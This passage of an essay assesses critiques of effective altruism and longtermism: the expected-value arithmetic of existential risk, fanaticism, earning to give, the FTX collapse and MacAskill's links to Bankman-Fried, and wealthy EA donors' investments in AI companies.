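This is too hasty, because parents deciding whether to have another child, and governments deciding how much to spend on preventing human extinction, face a version of the question whatever method they use. Crary is more persuasive about climate change. MacAskill's "best guess" was that some people would survive fifteen degrees of warming, and Ord thought thirteen degrees would be a calamity but not an existential catastrophe. Crary objects that sorting disasters by whether they end humanity makes the deaths of billions look secondary. She also points out that Ord expects environmental damage to cause political instability, which could lead to other existential risks, and asks why an indirect route to extinction should make the damage less urgent.

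Balwit had answered this objection before Crary wrote, arguing that longtermists are deciding where extra money would do the most good, and that climate change already receives $5–9 billion a year from philanthropists and hundreds of billions from governments and companies. This explains why a small group of donors might fund other causes, but it is not a reason to call the harm from climate change less important. Balwit also says that society should spend more on climate change.

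In her notes, Crary credits Angus Deaton and Iason Gabriel with early versions of the political objection, Setiya with the idea of "moral math" and Torres with the point about near-term suffering and death, and she thanks Torres for correspondence. She does not cite Srinivasan, although she did in her 2021 article. Her first note refers readers to that article, which is the only visible link to Srinivasan's essay. In another note she mentions the coda to the 2023 volume of critical essays, where Crary, Adams and Gruen criticise how longtermists treat non-human animals when they think about the future.

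### Tiny chances and long futures

A person who thinks extra lives do count can still doubt whether anyone should act on a probability of 10⁻²⁰. Philosophers call it fanaticism to prefer an extremely small chance of an enormous good to a certain, ordinary one. Fanaticism is harder to avoid than it sounds. Most people concerned only with saving lives would give up the certainty of saving a million people for a 90 per cent chance of saving two million. If each further offer multiplies the chance by 0.9 and doubles the number of people, someone who accepts 437 offers in all ends up with a chance of about 10⁻²⁰ of saving far more people than Bostrom imagined.

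To refuse the last gamble, you must either refuse one of the offers along the way or accept that each offer can be better than the one before without the last being better than the first. Some philosophers would ignore probabilities below a threshold, but then a tiny difference in the odds can determine whether billions of lives count at all. Srinivasan's appeal to absurdity is therefore less decisive than it looks, because every way of refusing the gamble also has an odd consequence.

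Other critics accept expected value reasoning but question the size of the future. A contributor to the blog of the Uehiro Centre, an Oxford institute for practical ethics, modelled a constant risk of catastrophe in every century. If that risk is *r* and a century is worth *v*, reducing this century's risk by a fraction *f* is worth *fv/r*. Even eliminating it is worth no more than *v/r*, which at a risk of 20 per cent per century is five times the value of a single century. That is a lot, but far from astronomical, because people who survive this century would face the same danger in the next and would probably not last long.

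To reach figures like 10⁵², longtermists therefore have to assume that the risk will fall to almost nothing and stay there. Many assume this because they think humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period. Ord, for instance, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from superintelligent machines this century at one in ten. But the higher the estimate for this century, the more longtermists need to explain why later centuries will be so much safer. This difficulty is among the best reasons to distrust the calculation Srinivasan mocked, though she did not raise it.

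### People alive now

Srinivasan contrasted preventing "some hypothetical x-risk" with helping "actual living people". The contrast doesn't hold if a catastrophe might happen within a few decades, because people alive now would be among its victims. Balwit mentions that some longtermists defend their work for this reason alone. The table shows how much the arithmetic depends on the size of the future.

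| Whose lives count | Number of lives | Reduction in risk | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future people, including digital minds | 10⁵², with a 1 per cent chance of being right | 10⁻²⁰ | 10³⁰ |
| People on Earth over the next billion years | 10¹⁶ | 10⁻⁸ | 100 million |
| People over the next million years | 8 trillion | 10⁻⁶ | 8 million |
| People alive now | 8 billion | 10⁻⁶ | 8,000 |

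At MacAskill's 2015 price of $3,400 a life, saving 8,000 people with bed nets would cost about $27 million. Counting only people alive now, work on AI matches bed nets if every $27 million lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million. Balwit put yearly spending on longtermist causes at roughly $200 million, which would have to lower the risk by about seven in a million to match bed nets. Someone who shares Ord's estimate of one in ten may find that easy to believe. But nobody has measured the reduction, and Srinivasan warned that a calculation becomes less useful as its figures become more uncertain.

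This argument avoids the numbers objection because it doesn't depend on digital minds, the value of extra lives or probabilities of 10⁻²⁰. But it also doesn't show that existential risk outweighs every other cause, because bed nets are a better use of money if safety research achieves too little. Srinivasan made the case look weaker than it was by saying that effective altruists wanted "to invest more money in AI research". Research into making AI safe is different from research into making it more powerful, though the same companies now do both.

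## Wealthy donors and the collapse of FTX

Srinivasan's self-interest objection was that EA's calculations are prone to "tell us exactly what we want to hear". She based it on the 2015 conference at Google's headquarters and on three men who paid for research into existential risk: Peter Thiel, a founder of PayPal; Jaan Tallinn, a developer of Skype; and Elon Musk of Tesla. All three had made their fortunes in technology, and effective altruists were telling them that humanity's survival might depend on technology.

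The member who opened the *Thread for discussing critical review of Doing Good Better* didn't accept that effective altruists were rationalising. The people around the charity evaluator GiveWell and the Centre for Effective Altruism had started with global poverty or, at GiveWell, American education. Hardly any had a background in technology, and they had come to support AI safety research after years of engaging with the arguments. This is good evidence that those people weren't rationalising, since someone looking for an excuse to work on computers wouldn't usually start with poverty or education.

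It doesn't explain why donors favour the cause, though, and donors can change a movement without changing anyone's mind. Suppose ten honest researchers reach ten different conclusions and a billionaire funds the two whose conclusions he likes. Those two can hire staff and recruit students, and after a few years most people in the movement may agree with them, even though nobody has deceived themselves.

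The spending figures give this worry partial support. *Sam Bankman-Fried and the effective altruism delusion* (McBain, 2023), a New Statesman article, cites an Economist analysis that found 40 per cent of EA's funding was going to longtermist causes by 2022. But *What can the philanthropic sector take from the downfall of Samuel Bankman-Fried* (Carmichael, 2023) cites estimates that global health received twice as much as AI and biosecurity combined. Dustin Moskovitz, a founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, among the movement's largest donors, had been GiveWell's partners since 2012, and funding bed nets does not flatter a software billionaire by implying that software matters most.

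The objection also applies to members' own comforts. Larissa Hesketh-Rowe, a former chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism, told McBain that as donations grew, people began to argue that taxis and nicer desks were worth paying for because they saved time. "The line of reasoning isn't completely wrong, but that's what makes it risky," she said. EA's British umbrella charity bought Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford, for £15 million to hold conferences in. One defender suggested that meeting in a building from 1480 might encourage people to think in centuries, but reasoning this flexible could justify buying almost any building.

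### Earning to give

Srinivasan compared a financier who earns to give with a doctor in a poor country. The financier donates $50,000 a year for forty years, or $2 million in total, which is enough to save about 580 people at $3,400 each. The doctor saves 300 people, but if a replacement would have saved 250 of them, becoming a doctor adds only 50 lives. On these figures, the financier does more than ten times as much good.

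MacAskill had applied the same reasoning to harm. If someone else would take a harmful banking job, the harm will happen whether or not you take it, and only the donations depend on you. Suppose the job does as much harm as *H* deaths, and that a fraction *p* of this harm would not have happened without you. The net benefit of taking it is then

580 − *pH* lives.

Under the replaceability argument, a banker who turns down a harmful job is very unlikely to prevent the harm, because someone else would take the job, so the size of the harm hardly matters to the decision. In an academic paper, MacAskill compared the philanthropic banker to Oskar Schindler, who supplied munitions to the Nazis and saved 1,200 Jews. If Schindler had refused, another manufacturer would have made the arms and saved nobody.

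As Srinivasan reported, MacAskill and his colleagues at 80,000 Hours had already retreated from this argument by 2015. They accepted that going into banking probably increases the number of bankers, which means *p* can be well above zero. They stopped recommending jobs they thought caused direct harm, such as selling products that no properly informed person would buy, and instead suggested consulting, technology start-ups and quantitative trading at hedge funds.

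Srinivasan's own objection, that it matters what you do with your life, doesn't depend on *p*. Schindler is a hard case for her because most people admire him even though he made weapons. But he was protecting people from murder, and someone can admire him without applying the same rule to graduates choosing a career.

80,000 Hours has since moved closer to her position. According to Carmichael, its guidelines tell readers not to pursue careers that involve fraud or violate people's rights, and to avoid work that does serious direct harm "in the vast majority of cases", even if the benefits seem to outweigh the harm. Carmichael points out that this wording lets people talk themselves into an exception.

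### Bankman-Fried and MacAskill

In 2012 MacAskill met Sam Bankman-Fried, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and advised him to earn to give. Two years later Bankman-Fried was working at Jane Street, a quantitative trading firm, and donating half his salary. 80,000 Hours still recommended this kind of job when Srinivasan wrote her essay. Bankman-Fried later founded Alameda Research, which traded cryptocurrency, and in 2019 the exchange FTX. His wealth peaked at more than $25 billion.

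In February 2022 Bankman-Fried launched the FTX Future Fund, which pledged to spend up to $1 billion in its first year. MacAskill was an unpaid adviser. By June the fund reported spending $132 million. McBain found that $36.5 million of this went to organisations under an umbrella charity whose board of trustees MacAskill chaired, and that he had co-founded at least four of those organisations. MacAskill also offered to introduce Bankman-Fried to Musk as a possible partner in buying Twitter. When Musk asked whether MacAskill vouched for Bankman-Fried, he answered, "Very much so!"

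FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and prosecutors accused Bankman-Fried of defrauding its customers, whom he owed about $8 billion. A New York court convicted him a year later.

According to McBain, nobody has suggested that EA's leaders knew about the fraud. But half of Alameda's staff had left in 2018, accusing Bankman-Fried of being unethical and misreporting figures. McBain's interviews supported earlier reports that people had repeatedly warned MacAskill and others about him. *Sam Bankman-Fried, Effective Altruism, and the Question of Complicity*, in the New Yorker, concluded that the leaders could not have known FTX would collapse but had "every incentive to ignore warnings". Srinivasan had suspected effective altruists of believing what suited them about causes, and they seem to have done the same with Bankman-Fried.

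Carmichael replies that the warnings alleged no crime and might have been rumours from disgruntled colleagues, and that investors such as the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan didn't see the collapse coming either. The comparison with investors is a weaker defence of EA's leaders than it seems, because they had received the warnings, which were not public.

### Whether the ideas were to blame

In *A personal statement on FTX*, posted that November, MacAskill wrote that if those involved had committed fraud, they had "entirely abandoned the principles of the effective altruism community". This is a fair defence of the principles, because one man's crime doesn't show that a movement's principles are wrong.

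Bankman-Fried did, however, justify taking risks with an argument that starts from EA's way of counting. A second billion dollars adds little to the life of someone who spends it on himself, but if he gives it away, it may do nearly as much good as the first. He concluded that people who earn to give should gamble more aggressively than others. He said that he would repeatedly play double or nothing with the world's population at odds of 51 to 49. Each round raises the expected population by 2 per cent, so after ten rounds it is 22 per cent higher, but the chance that anyone is still alive is about one in 840.

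A person could accept all of this and still refuse to gamble with customers' money. Nobody knows how much the argument influenced what Bankman-Fried did. Toby Ord, whom Carmichael quotes, said that if Bankman-Fried was still a utilitarian, he was a "naive" one who made a mistake philosophers had warned against for centuries. Bankman-Fried told a reporter after the collapse that his talk about ethics had been largely a front.

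If that was true, his crime reveals little about EA's principles, but it suggests that the movement's leaders couldn't tell a believer from someone who had learned to sound like one. MacAskill came close to admitting this in June 2023, when he wrote that he would be less likely in future to assume that people have integrity because they are vegan or have credible plans to give away their wealth.

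Some members wanted a fuller investigation. One member's Forum post, *To what extent and how did EA indirectly contribute to...*, written after Bankman-Fried went to prison, argued that the movement needed to work out what had contributed to the crime, for the sake of integrity rather than public relations. That argument is compatible with MacAskill's defence, because sound principles don't guarantee that an organisation will check its donors.

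### Who went back to the essay

Srinivasan warned that EA flattered the rich, but she did not predict the collapse of FTX and said nothing about fraud or cryptocurrency. A critic using the pseudonym Sven Rone came much closer to predicting it in September 2022, two months before the bankruptcy. Rone, whom Carmichael quotes, wrote that EA had an incentive to please Bankman-Fried and adopt his views, and that any scandal involving him would inevitably damage EA.

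Two of the retrospectives nevertheless cite Srinivasan's essay. McBain quotes her charge that effective altruists try to understand power only "to better align" themselves with it, and her remark that this must comfort people who enjoy the status quo. McBain presents her as an early critic of EA's political quietism, so the citation mainly concerns the political objection. But McBain then calls EA a radical movement that "bankers and billionaires could buy into", which connects Srinivasan's political point to the donors.

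Carmichael, who teaches public policy at Carleton University in Ottawa, quotes the essay in all three parts of his series that set out criticisms of EA. At one point he quotes it carelessly, joining two separate passages so that Srinivasan seems to state as fact that ambitious young people "don't want to hear about the iniquities of the system". She had offered this as a guess about why MacAskill left the subject out, introducing it with "Perhaps he senses".

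Other critics make similar arguments, which is weaker evidence of influence. Carmichael quotes an anonymous group of effective altruists who wrote in early 2023 that the movement's priorities "align remarkably well" with the concerns of technology billionaires, and that relying on a few such donors gave members a reason to accept the donors' beliefs. This self-interest objection is fuller than Srinivasan's because it explains how the money would affect what people believe. But people inside the movement could have noticed this without reading her.

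In *The predictably grievous harms of Effective Altruism*, a post on Oxford University Press's blog, Gruen writes that "catastrophic financial hustles" in cryptocurrency had started to expose EA's dangers. Alice Crary, who edited the 2023 volume of critical essays with her, gives the scandal less importance. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, Crary calls the suspected fraud of donors such as Bankman-Fried "a sideshow to the main event". She thinks longtermism would be just as corrupt if its supporters obeyed every law. In her view, longtermists don't criticise the economy that made their donors rich, and so let the donors see themselves as saviours of the world when they are complicit in its injustices.

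Crary's complaint is closer to Srinivasan's than the accusations of fraud are, although Crary doesn't cite Srinivasan there. It also limits what critics can take from FTX, because if the fraud is incidental, the collapse does little to confirm Crary's account of longtermism, and she needs other evidence that the movement is corrupt.

### Shares in AI companies

When Srinivasan wrote, technology investors could take pride in the idea that AI might decide humanity's future. By 2023, many of EA's donors also had a financial interest in AI. McBain reported that Open Philanthropy, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, had been an early backer of OpenAI. Bankman-Fried was one of the largest funders of Anthropic, which promises to make AI safer, and Moskovitz and Tallinn had backed it too. Thiel and Musk were early investors in OpenAI and DeepMind. All three donors Srinivasan named had therefore invested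 in companies building the technology. When someone on the EA Forum asked what the movement had achieved, one member replied, with a crying emoji, that it had played a substantial role in founding all three leading AI companies.

EA has depended heavily on a few wealthy donors. Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours estimated in 2021 that people had committed about $46 billion to the movement. Much of it came from donors such as Moskovitz and Tuna, whose fortune McBain puts at $25 billion.

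EA's critics argue that donors who own shares in AI companies stand to gain from influencing how governments regulate AI. A financial interest is a better reason for suspicion than a flattering belief, but it can be a reason either to support or to oppose safety research. Shareholders may profit if the research makes a company's products easier to trust, or if regulation keeps out competitors, but they may lose a great deal if the research persuades governments to slow the company down. Srinivasan could only ask why technology investors liked the cause, whereas critics can now check whether these donors also fund work that could lower the value of their shares.
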